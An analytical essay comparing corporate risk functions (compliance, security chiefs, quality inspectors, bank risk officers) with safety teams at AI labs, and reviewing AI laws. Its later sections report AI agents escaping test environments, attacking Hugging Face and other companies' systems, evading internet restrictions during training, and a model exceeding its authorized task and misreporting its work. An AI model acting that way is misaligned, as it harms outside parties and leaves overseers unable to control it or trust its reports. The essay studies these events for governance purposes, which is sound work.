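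Experts disagree about the Justice Department's position on whom compliance officers should report to. Kusserow (2024), in *Compliance Program FAQs Part I*, lists the department among the authorities that want them to report to the chief executive. *From Healthcare Sector, a Big Push for CCO Autonomy*, published by the compliance software company NAVEX, says that prosecutors should consider the officer's autonomy under the department's guidance, but that the guidance does not expressly require separation from the general counsel. NAVEX's reading is better, because the guidance includes a question about where a company houses its compliance staff and lists the legal department as one possible answer.

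The contest over whether lawyers should oversee the compliance officer is mostly settled in American health care and still open elsewhere. Kusserow put the share of organizations where they do at 15 percent in 2023. The contest is mostly settled in health care because one public authority took a position, repeated it for two decades and could impose it on companies that had broken the law.

### Information security and the technology department

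Companies first put security inside the information technology (IT) department because the work was largely managing passwords, networks and software updates. The head of security, usually called the chief information security officer (CISO), reported to the chief information officer, who ran the company's computers. Executives judge a chief information officer by whether systems are cheap, fast and always available. Fixing a security flaw may mean shutting a system down for a night, and a CISO who reports to the chief information officer has to ask the person responsible for keeping it running to accept the outage.

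Andy Ellis, a former chief security officer of the internet company Akamai, told Fortune (2024) that having security chiefs report to the chief information officer creates "unhealthy tension". One reason he gave was that a security chief has to protect all of a company's technology, including what it sells, but the chief information officer may run only the office systems. Ellis wanted security chiefs to report to the chief executive so that they could influence new ventures from the start. His second choice was the chief technology officer, but that would be a doubtful choice for an AI lab, where the chief technology officer may be responsible for finishing the next model.

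Surveys show that security chiefs' titles have changed more than their reporting lines. IANS Research and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 662 security chiefs (MSSP Alert). In large companies, the share with executive-level titles rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025 (Channel Insider, *CISOs Increasingly Positioned as Executive Leaders*). But 64 percent of all security chiefs still reported to a technology executive, and only 11 percent reported to the chief executive. Finance, risk and legal chiefs each had 5 percent reporting to them (CSO Online, 2026). Even among security chiefs with executive titles at companies with revenue above $1 billion, only 44 percent reported to someone outside technology (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles*).

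Splunk, which sells security software, published very different figures. In its survey, 84 percent of security chiefs in health care and 34 percent in financial services reported to the chief executive. The difference between the surveys is too large to be sampling noise. They may have reached different kinds of company, or some respondents may have counted a "dotted line" (a secondary duty to keep an executive informed) as reporting. A single survey is therefore a poor basis for describing the profession.

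Access to the board has become routine, but it can have little effect. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which 95 percent of security chiefs regularly updated their boards, though many directors mainly listened.

A separate reporting line can also do harm. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had moved its security staff from the technology department to the legal department years before its 2017 data breach. That March, security staff emailed more than 400 people, telling them to fix a critical software flaw within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on the system that handled consumers' disputes, and attackers stole the records of about 148 million people. A House Oversight Committee report in 2018 blamed the breach partly on the split between the two departments. Security staff were independent of the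 people who ran the computers but could not make sure those people acted on a warning.

### Personal liability at Uber and SolarWinds

Two legal cases changed what security chiefs had at stake. One began in 2016, when hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign a statement that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, but the company did not tell the commission about this one. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, so the case is little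 guide to how courts would treat a security chief who fails to prevent a breach but reports it honestly.

The SolarWinds case worried even people who had hidden nothing from an investigator. SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, disclosed in 2020 that attackers had planted malicious code in one of its updates. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about its security. Part of the SEC's evidence came from internal presentations in which Brown had warned colleagues about weak security. The case "alarmed in-house gatekeepers", according to Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025). American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports a fear that such cases would discourage security chiefs from recording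 weaknesses.

In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, leaving mainly those about a security statement on the company's website. The parties reached a settlement in principle a year later, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), but the SEC permanently dropped the case on November 20, 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, and the dismissal does not protect other security chiefs.

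Liability can help a security chief gain authority, because someone who may be sued over a system can reasonably demand a say in how the company runs it. It can also make the job less attractive. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 650 security chiefs, lists "mounting personal liability" among the ways the role is growing. TechTarget reports that in the IANS survey, 52 percent said they could not manage their responsibilities with the resources they had, and 69 percent were open to changing jobs. But heavy workloads would explain those answers even without the lawsuit against Brown.

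### Quality inspectors and total quality management

In early factories, the foreman was usually responsible for both output and quality, so he had good reason to pass a faulty part when he was behind on his daily target. Large manufacturers gradually moved inspectors into a separate department under a chief inspector, who did not answer to the production manager. Joseph Juran, an engineer who began his career at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago, recalled that the plant had about 40,000 employees in the late 1920s, 5,200 of them in inspection.

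Statistics gave these departments the abstract knowledge that Abbott considered essential. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric, designed the control chart. An inspector measures samples over time and plots the results between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. If a machine cuts rods averaging 10 millimeters with a standard deviation of 0.01, the limits are 9.97 and 10.03. When variation follows a normal distribution, only about three measurements in a thousand fall outside the limits by chance, so an outlier is a good reason to stop the machine and look for a cause. These methods spread through wartime production, and American specialists founded a professional society in 1946.

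Some leading specialists then argued against relying on inspectors. Armand Feigenbaum wrote in the 1950s that design, purchasing and production all affect quality, so a single department cannot be responsible for it. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who taught in Japan, urged companies to stop depending on mass inspection. An inspector finds a defect only after the company has paid to make it, and workers may take less care if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. American companies widely adopted these ideas in the 1980s, after losing customers to Japanese manufacturers. They called the approach total quality management, and machine operators began to check their own work.

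Many inspectors lost their jobs or took up other work. The specialists who remained focused on training, auditing, analyzing data and approving suppliers. In Abbott's terms, quality departments exchanged full jurisdiction for an intellectual settlement. That settlement was unstable, as he would have predicted, because engineers learned the statistics and needed less help. Until 2015, ISO 9001, the main international standard for quality management, required each company to appoint a manager responsible for its quality system. The 2015 revision gave those duties to top management in general. Drug manufacturing is an exception because US regulations require a quality unit with the power to reject a batch.

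Both arrangements depend on records that production workers create. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and refitted it without four bolts. Nobody had recorded its removal, so no inspector knew to check it. AI labs could have the same problem if a research team changes a model after its safety tests and does not record that the change requires new tests.

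### Personnel managers and ambiguous law

Quality specialists could point to faulty parts as evidence, but personnel managers had less to point to and gained much of their authority by telling executives what the law required.

American employers could traditionally fire people for almost any reason. By the 1980s, courts in some states had accepted an exception called implied contract. If an employee handbook suggested that the company would dismiss people only for good cause, a dismissed worker could sue the company for breaking that promise. *Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) estimated the actual risk of these suits from published cases in six states and compared it with what professionals wrote about the risk in personnel and law journals.

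Edelman and colleagues found a "striking disparity". Personnel journals exaggerated both the number of wrongful-discharge suits and how often workers won them. One article was titled *Wrongful Discharge: The Tip of the Iceberg?*, and another described an "explosion" of litigation. Journals for practicing lawyers were somewhat more accurate but still overstated the danger, while academic law reviews were much more balanced. A 1988 RAND study put the annual cost of jury trials at $2.56 per worker, or $25,600 for a company with 10,000 employees. Edelman and colleagues arrived at an even lower figure.

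The alarming numbers were real. The Mackinac Center, an American think tank that supports free markets, cites a study in which workers won 70 percent of cases and received $486,812 on average. But a few very large awards had raised that average, and the median was $124,150. Few dismissed workers ever reached a jury, so writers who reported only court outcomes made a rare event look common. *New Developments in Wrongful Discharge*, an article for managers, added that managers could be sued individually and so had "their own assets at stake".

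Most of the recommended remedies were things that personnel managers and lawyers provide, such as formal evaluations, standard dismissal procedures and new wording for handbooks. The writers may have been honest, but advisers have a reason to overestimate risk. They look foolish if they underestimate it and a lawsuit follows, and if they overestimate it they can always say that the precautions worked.

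The study relies on published cases, which leave out private settlements and many trial verdicts and so understate what disputes cost. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006) later found in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* that the implied-contract exception reduced employment rates by 0.8 to 1.7 percent in states that adopted it. The exception may have harmed employers in ways that don't appear in court records, such as by leading them to keep poor workers for longer. Employers may also have hired less because they believed the journals. The study by Edelman and colleagues therefore supports the claim that professionals overstated the threat of lawsuits, but it does not show that the doctrine was harmless.

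Harvard sociologist Frank Dobbin gives a similar account of discrimination law in *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009). He writes that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related rules "outlawed discrimination without saying what it was" (quoted in Glass's review of the book). Several agencies and courts shared enforcement, so executives could not tell what would satisfy them. Personnel managers proposed practices they already knew how to run, including written job descriptions, open advertising of vacancies and formal grievance procedures.

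Personnel managers' authority grew in stages. Companies copied one another's programs, partly because doing less than competitors might look negligent. Judges had no better measure of fair treatment, so they began to accept these programs as evidence of good faith. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Private corporate standards had acquired the value of public ones, as Musselin (2011) puts it. Congress had never given personnel managers this authority, but an employer who ignored their advice now ran a legal risk.

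When political support for affirmative action weakened in the early 1980s, the same specialists presented diversity training as a way to raise productivity. According to the Harvard Gazette (2009), many of their programs emphasized process over outcomes and could flourish without measurable results. In a 2006 study of 708 workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black men in management, and that making specific people responsible for increasing it worked better.

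An ambiguous AI law could strengthen a staff group in the same way. If a law required "appropriate testing" before a release, lawyers could interpret this as a signed record of each test, while a preparedness team could interpret it as two weeks of attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. If one lab adopted the lawyers' version, the others copied it and a court accepted it, lawyers would control the meaning of adequate testing without having run a test. There are few frontier labs, so one company's template could quickly become the norm. Safety staff also have a reason to exaggerate legal risk, since the ethics workers whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found it their most persuasive argument. Executives should ask how often the threatened penalty has been imposed, though AI law is so new that the answer may be of little use.

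### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

The conflict of interest carries over best to AI labs. A safety tester who reports to the head of model training is in much the same position as a security chief under a chief information officer, or an inspector under a foreman. The Equifax breach suggests that a separate reporting line is not enough, since testers also need a way to make sure that researchers act on their findings. The fears about written warnings carry over too, because a tester who writes that a model is unsafe creates evidence that a prosecutor could use against the lab. A lawyer may suggest softer wording or a phone call instead. Labs could send more safety findings through lawyers to gain legal privilege, but outside assessors might then see less.

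One advantage the older departments have over most AI risk teams is settled professional standards. A hospital's compliance officer can compare a bill with detailed payment rules, and a security chief can cite published lists of controls that other companies and auditors recognize. These standards let a junior employee contradict a senior one without relying on personal judgment. AI safety testers cannot do this as easily because their benchmarks often give conflicting results.

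The older departments' other advantage was a record of past losses. Manufacturers counted returned products, hospitals knew what fraud settlements cost, and security chiefs can describe breaches at companies like their own. This record helps a department argue for its budget, but it can also be used to expose exaggeration, as the court records were with wrongful discharge. Nobody has a comparable record for the worst harms that labs' safety frameworks cover, such as thousands of deaths from a biological weapon. A team that warns of such harm therefore cannot show how often it happens, though the lack of past cases doesn't let critics conclude that the risk is small.

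A control chart also needs a stable process. It can detect a change in a machine that makes the same rod every day, but each new model comes from a different training run and may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. The method suits a released model better. Trust-and-safety staff could chart the daily share of conversations that users report and investigate a sudden rise. Letting product teams check their own work, as total quality management proposes, is also fairly safe for such frequent, visible harm, because mistakes soon show up in the figures. It is much riskier for rare and severe harm, where a product team could skip the checks for years before anyone noticed.

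Of the groups inside a lab, information security most resembles its counterpart in other industries. It has established methods and a long history of losses, which may help explain why Anthropic was willing to move product engineers to security work in 2026. Since the attack on Hugging Face, labs have also had the start of a record of losses from models that break into other companies' systems. Alignment teams may find it easier to win arguments about that danger than about one that has never occurred, even if the second is larger.

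## Dedicated safety teams against safety as everyone's job

Factories that adopted total quality management gave production workers much of the inspectors' work. AI labs face a similar choice. A dedicated safety team is a separate unit that works mainly on risk, and its managers are not also responsible for the product or the training run. Under integrated safety, members of research or product teams do the risk work and report to those teams' leaders. OpenAI moved toward integration in July 2026, when it placed its safety teams under a research executive.

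### The argument for integration

Supporters of integration argue that safety staff can do more good inside the teams that build models. They say that risks arise during design and training, that the people doing this work see them first, and that a separate team arrives after the important choices have been made and is easy to ignore.

GPT-4o's flattery arose in training, so a team that tested only the finished model could have detected the problem but not prevented it. Other risks, such as the theft of model weights, begin outside training, and a training researcher may never encounter them. Even when a risk begins in training, the researcher who chose the reward signal may be a poor judge of the risk, having already decided that the signal was a good idea.

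People close to the work often notice problems early. TNW pointed out that when a company concentrates risk work in a central team, the people closest to the models don't write the assessments. But what they notice may never become a formal finding, as happened with GPT-4o. They also get used to faults they see every day. A researcher who has watched a model cheat in a hundred training runs may regard the cheating as a nuisance, while a newcomer would be alarmed.

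There is plenty of evidence that separate teams join projects late. One responsible-AI worker, for example, joined three months before launch. TNW adds that colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central team instead of acting on them. A defender of separate teams could answer that access rules cause the delay, and a company can change those rules without moving anyone to another department. It could give testers a copy of each model at fixed points in training. Managers can also ignore a tester who works inside their own team, and fewer people will hear about it.

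### The argument for a dedicated team

The argument for dedicated safety teams is that employees judged on speed will discount risk, that nobody has to answer for a failure if everyone is responsible for safety, and that somebody must look at all the risks together.

Banks have a version of the incentive problem. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, explain that traders and executives with large performance bonuses gain from bets that usually pay off but occasionally cause enormous losses, and that they can exploit gaps in the bank's own measurements to make those bets. A research leader whose promotion depends on a release date has a milder form of the same incentive. A lab could change what it rewards, for instance by counting safety findings toward promotion. A separate safety team can also be biased. Specialists can exaggerate a danger, as personnel managers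 did with wrongful-discharge suits, and safety staff may own shares in the lab whose models they test.

When everyone shares responsibility for safety, each person may leave it to others. McCormack and colleagues heard about departments that each wanted another to handle compliance. TNW observes that when a lab has a named safety team, regulators, reporters and employees know whom to blame after something goes wrong. But a lab that spreads safety work across its teams can also name an owner for each risk, as xAI does. A dedicated team may have to answer for a product it never controlled, and other staff may worry less about safety because it is officially someone else's job.

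The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 shows why somebody has to combine the risks. Ellul and Yerramilli quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said that senior managers at some firms did not realize how exposed they were to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). The firms had mortgages on their books, but they were also exposed through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities. A lab faces the same danger when separate groups each know one worrying fact about a model and nobody combines them. But a committee may be enough to do that, and a central team that reads only summaries can misjudge the individual facts.

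The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for integration is mainly about where safety staff work and how early they see a model, while the case for a dedicated team is mainly about who sets their pay, who hears their findings and who combines them. A lab can give its safety staff early access without letting the head of training decide their promotions.

### Embedded staff and the three lines

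In one mixed design, safety staff work inside a training team but report to a separate head of safety. Suppose a tester sits with 12 researchers who are training a coding model. She sees their results every day and can ask for an extra test in the first week. The head of safety, who has no release date to meet, decides her pay. If the research leader asks her to omit a worrying result from a report, she can refuse without risking her job. Huising's health physicists were in a similar position because they visited laboratories constantly but did not work for the professors they checked.

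The tester will still depend on the researchers for information, computing time and perhaps friendship. A lab could protect testers' independence by moving them to a new team every year, but the testers would then lose some of the familiarity that made embedding useful. OpenAI's structure since July differs from this design because the executive who oversees its safety teams also has research responsibilities. The Next Web reports that critics worry a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

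A more elaborate design divides risk work among operating managers, risk specialists and auditors. The Institute of Internal Auditors adopted it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", according to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*. At a bank, a lending manager approves a loan, a risk specialist sets limits and challenges doubtful loans, and an internal auditor checks whether both did their jobs. In a lab, researchers and product managers would build a model, preparedness and security staff would test and challenge it, and an auditor would check that the tests were sound and complete.

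In July 2020 the IIA (2020) revised the design and dropped "of defense" from its name, partly because decisions about risk also involve opportunities. The IIA allows a company to integrate the work of risk specialists with that of operating managers or give it to a dedicated team, and operating managers remain responsible for managing risk either way. Risk specialists may report directly to the board, but because they take part in management's decisions they are "never fully independent from management". Only the auditors are fully independent. They answer to the board, which hires and fires their chief, and they may not vouch for work they were recently responsible for.

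This last rule would be hard for an AI lab to follow. The people best able to judge whether a test drew out a model's full ability are often the ones who designed it. Alignment researchers also check their own work when they invent a training method and then measure whether it made the model safer. Outside assessors could do some of the auditing if they had enough access.

Advisense's *New Perspective On The Three Lines of Defense* (2020) summarizes criticisms of the original design, including that it creates rigid departments that work in isolation. The consultancy also reports that trust fell after scandals at organizations that had all three lines clearly in place. Those scandals show that the design is not enough to prevent every failure, but judging whether it helps would also require counting scandals at similar organizations without it.

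### Evidence from banks

Ellul and Yerramilli's study, which the Journal of Finance published in 2013, is the best-known attempt to measure whether powerful risk managers make a company safer. They examined 72 publicly listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From public filings, they gave each company a yearly score for the strength and independence of its risk management, based on six facts:

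- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, with responsibility for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

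The researchers combined the six facts using principal component analysis, so they did not have to decide how much each fact should count. Ren and colleagues applied the same technique to AI benchmarks. The researchers used pay as a rough measure of power, but had to estimate it for many risk officers because companies disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives.

They measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5 to 13 percent lower tail risk, depending on the method. For an average company, that would mean a fall of 4.1 to 4.4 percent on the worst days instead of 4.7 percent.

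This correlation does not establish that risk managers prevented losses. A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer but would have avoided dangerous loans without one. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The companies with the worst tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterward, and their risk management scores stayed lower through 2009. Lasting differences in culture therefore seem to affect both how much risk a bank takes and how it treats its risk managers. But a bank that plans to take large risks also has more reason to hire strong risk managers, which would hide some of their effect.

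Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for lasting differences between companies by comparing each company with itself over time, and the correlation remained. But a new chief executive could produce the same correlation by cutting risky lending and promoting the risk officer in the same year. To address this, they predicted each company's later score from the average rise in scores between 1998 and 2000 among other companies of similar size. They reasoned that a company might copy its peers, whose changes should not otherwise affect its own losses years later. The results held, but the method works only if companies of similar size did not share some other change that affected their later risk. A 1999 law that loosened restrictions on banks may have been such a change. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded only that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole pattern.

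At first, companies with high scores seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but this result disappeared after a fuller adjustment for company size. So the study does not clearly show how strong risk managers would have kept their banks safer. The researchers also separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight and compared each company with itself over time. Neither measure had a significant link with tail risk, so a lab could not tell from this which part of the score to imitate.

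Later studies are less encouraging. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these roles with banks that already had them. The banks that added them did not become safer relative to the others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) describes an extended version of the study with 120 statistical tests. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of the tests and significantly higher in 14 percent, and the rest showed no significant effect.

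These findings are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's because the two studies measured different things. Dodd-Frank forced banks to create a role, which a reluctant bank could fill with someone who had little power, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the role had. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also summarize a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. That supports a separate reporting line, though share returns don't measure safety directly.

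Risk specialists may even encourage risk. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, tried to explain why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many banks appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that these experts wanted the highest return for a given level of risk, which made derivatives attractive. Pernell said in a release from the American Sociological Association that the officers "rebranded themselves" and reduced the financial cushions that protected banks from mistakes. Other managers may have become less careful once their bank had a risk officer. A lab's safety team could change in the same way if it won influence by helping product teams get as close to a threshold as possible.

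In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues argue that a risk committee can be valuable even if the bank's risk does not fall. Directors who trust the bank's measurements may accept a risk they would otherwise have refused, so a bank may reasonably take more risk after appointing a committee. Likewise, a lab with excellent tests might reasonably release a model that a lab with weak tests should hold back, so the number of risky releases is a poor measure of a safety team's quality.

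None of these studies compares a dedicated risk team with a well-run integrated one. They suggest that a risk officer needs real standing in the company, but they do not show that a lab with good testers inside its research teams would be safer if it moved them to a dedicated team.

### The Hugging Face attack and the merger

OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face only days after OpenAI merged safety and research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke told staff in the week before the attack that he was leaving. A new reporting line has little effect in a few days on how engineers build a test environment or train the models they put in it, so most of the relevant decisions were probably made under the old structure. The attack is therefore poor evidence against the new structure. It is not strong evidence against the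 old one either, because Anthropic, which organizes its safety work differently, also had models break into real companies' systems during tests.

The process of merging the teams could still have contributed, because during such a change two managers may each assume that the other is checking a test. Axios, citing Wired, describes a "messy reorganization" of alignment teams at around the time OpenAI's models were escaping their test environments. No published evidence shows that managers at OpenAI made this mistake, but if they did, that would be a reason to reorganize more carefully, whichever structure the company wanted.

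California is suing OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was the "predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI has the problem that Ellul and Yerramilli found in banks, where attitudes to risk affect both a company's structure and its losses. Changing who reports to whom might then achieve little.

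### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

By September, OpenAI's merged structure was more than two months old. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model failed to meet internal standards for safety and alignment. In tests, it sometimes went beyond its authorized task without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized behavior.

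OpenAI could therefore still stop a release after the merger, but the new structure's role is unclear. Mint credits the safety team with finding the problems, while NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions only researchers. Neither reports who recommended stopping the release or whether anyone objected.

OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. California had served it with a subpoena that month over the Hugging Face attack. On September 25, three days before news of the decision broke, the company reported that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, so releasing a more independent agent in October would have looked strange. Customers also would not have wanted a coding agent that misreported its own work, and a product manager could have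 objected to the release without a safety team's help.

The reports also differ on how final the decision was. Moon (2026) calls it a cancellation in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, while Mint's headline describes a pause. A short delay would have hurt OpenAI less, so it would be weaker evidence of the safety staff's influence.

### Measurements that would decide the dispute

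Knowing when OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would be more informative than knowing that the company decided to shelve it. If testers inside research noticed the faults in August and spent a month trying to correct them, integration gave those testers the early role that Mark Chen had promised. If they found the faults in late September, they were working much like a separate team that checks a finished model. For each serious fault, a lab could record the stage at which someone first noticed it and how long passed before a formal report and before a decision.

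The September training incident shows that labs can collect such figures. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's published rule for critical alarms allows 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false, though it is unclear whether the rule covered this one. A lab could compare many alarms of similar severity to learn whether teams stop runs sooner when the responder reports to research or to a separate head.

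To compare safety testers inside research teams with a separate safety team, a lab would have to count the faults each group finds separately from the faults it reports. Suppose the lab plants 40 known faults in models and test environments. The integrated testers notice 30 but report only 15, while the separate team notices 20 and reports 18. Executives would learn of more faults from the separate team even though it found fewer. The integrated structure would still be better if its testers had quietly repaired the other 15 faults, but worse if they had ignored them. The lab would therefore also have to track repairs. It would need to track false alarms too, because a team that flags everything will report every real fault.

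Disasters are too rare to compare directly, so labs would have to compare smaller faults and hope that the same structure works for larger ones. They could make the comparison fairer by changing the reporting line at different times for different projects. If half the projects moved their testers to a separate head in January and the other half in July, the lab could compare the two groups between those months, when both had the same chief executive and company culture. OpenAI instead moved all its safety teams at once, in the same month as the attack.

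To test the claim about incentives, a lab could track the pay and promotions of everyone who recommended delaying a release, for two years afterward, and compare them with those of colleagues who did similar work but never recommended a delay. If the people who recommended delays fell behind under research leaders but not under a separate head, staff would have good reason to prefer a separate head, even if both groups were equally good at finding faults.

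## Laws that decide which function owns a risk

Executives can put safety testers under the head of research one year and under a separate safety chief the next. A law can remove that choice by specifying who is responsible for a risk in every company of a certain kind. It can require a role, protect the independence of the person who holds it, give that person a legal power, or make a named person liable for failures. Most laws combine two or three of these, and in older industries the results have depended heavily on the combination.

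### Rules for banks, personal data, medicines and health software

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires the largest American bank holding companies, now those with at least $100 billion in assets, to appoint a chief risk officer who has managed risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer oversees the company's risk limits and reports directly to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. But the rule doesn't give the officer the right to stop a loan or a trade, so a chief executive who disagrees can go ahead if the directors allow it.

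American guidance on model risk deals with a problem closer to that of AI labs, which is that a bank's mathematical models can be wrong or misused. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. In April 2026 the banking regulators replaced that guidance with a version that leaves more to each bank's judgment and does not cover generative AI. Because this is guidance, a bank can still choose which department reviews its models.

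Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to assign a list of responsibilities to named executives, whom regulators must approve. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the executive in charge of that area if they can prove that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers then had trouble using them. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that a supplier was ready. The regime lets a bank organize a computer migration as it likes, but because a named executive is responsible, two departments cannot each assume that the other is.

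The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does more to protect a role. Organizations whose main business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer. The employer may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer can hold a second post only if it creates no conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The role is still mostly advisory, since the company decides how to use the data and is responsible for any breach.

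US federal rules require every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, labels and finished batches, so a production manager cannot ship a batch without the unit's approval.

Unlike these rules, the British health service's standards reserve the job for one profession. The clinical safety officer whom Yoo and colleagues describe must be a registered clinician. Of these examples, the standards come closest to the legal monopolies that Abbott studied. The software company picks the officer, but a clinician who signs a misleading safety document could lose their professional registration as well as their job.

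### AI laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Mayer Brown (2025) lists what the framework must describe, including "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", but the list doesn't specify who must be in charge. A lab could put its head of research, a lawyer or a committee in charge of catastrophic risk and still comply, as long as it described the arrangement accurately.

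SB 53 affects authority inside a lab because it lets the state enforce the lab's own written promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that combined strong cyber skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. Whoever drafts the framework therefore decides much of what the lab is legally required to do, and the threat of a penalty gives lawyers a reason to take part in the drafting. The threat is modest, since legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

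New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required each large developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, a small step toward the British regime. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state adopted a version that closely follows SB 53 and lets companies describe their own governance. The Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. It has required banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer since 2017, so it has experience with mandatory roles if the state later wants one for AI.

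The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits developers to assigning four kinds of responsibility for severe risks, and suggests suitable people for each.

| Responsibility | Who would normally hold it | Typical post |
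|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Risk committee |
| Owning the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it | Head of research or head of product |
| Supporting and monitoring the process | At least one executive who does not run that work | Chief risk officer |
| Giving assurance that the process works | Someone supported by internal audit or an equivalent | Chief audit executive |

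The code names the kinds of owner a risk should have, but the company still chooses the people. It discourages a common combination, in which one executive owns a risk and is also the only executive who monitors it. Anthropic's chief science officer or OpenAI's vice president of research and safety could therefore own a risk, but could not be the only executive monitoring it. Either company may have given the monitoring to somebody else.

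The code also commits developers to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had only a loosely worded promise of computing power and no regulator to complain to. A regulator would still have to decide how much is enough, and a company that trains models on thousands of chips could reasonably dispute the figure.

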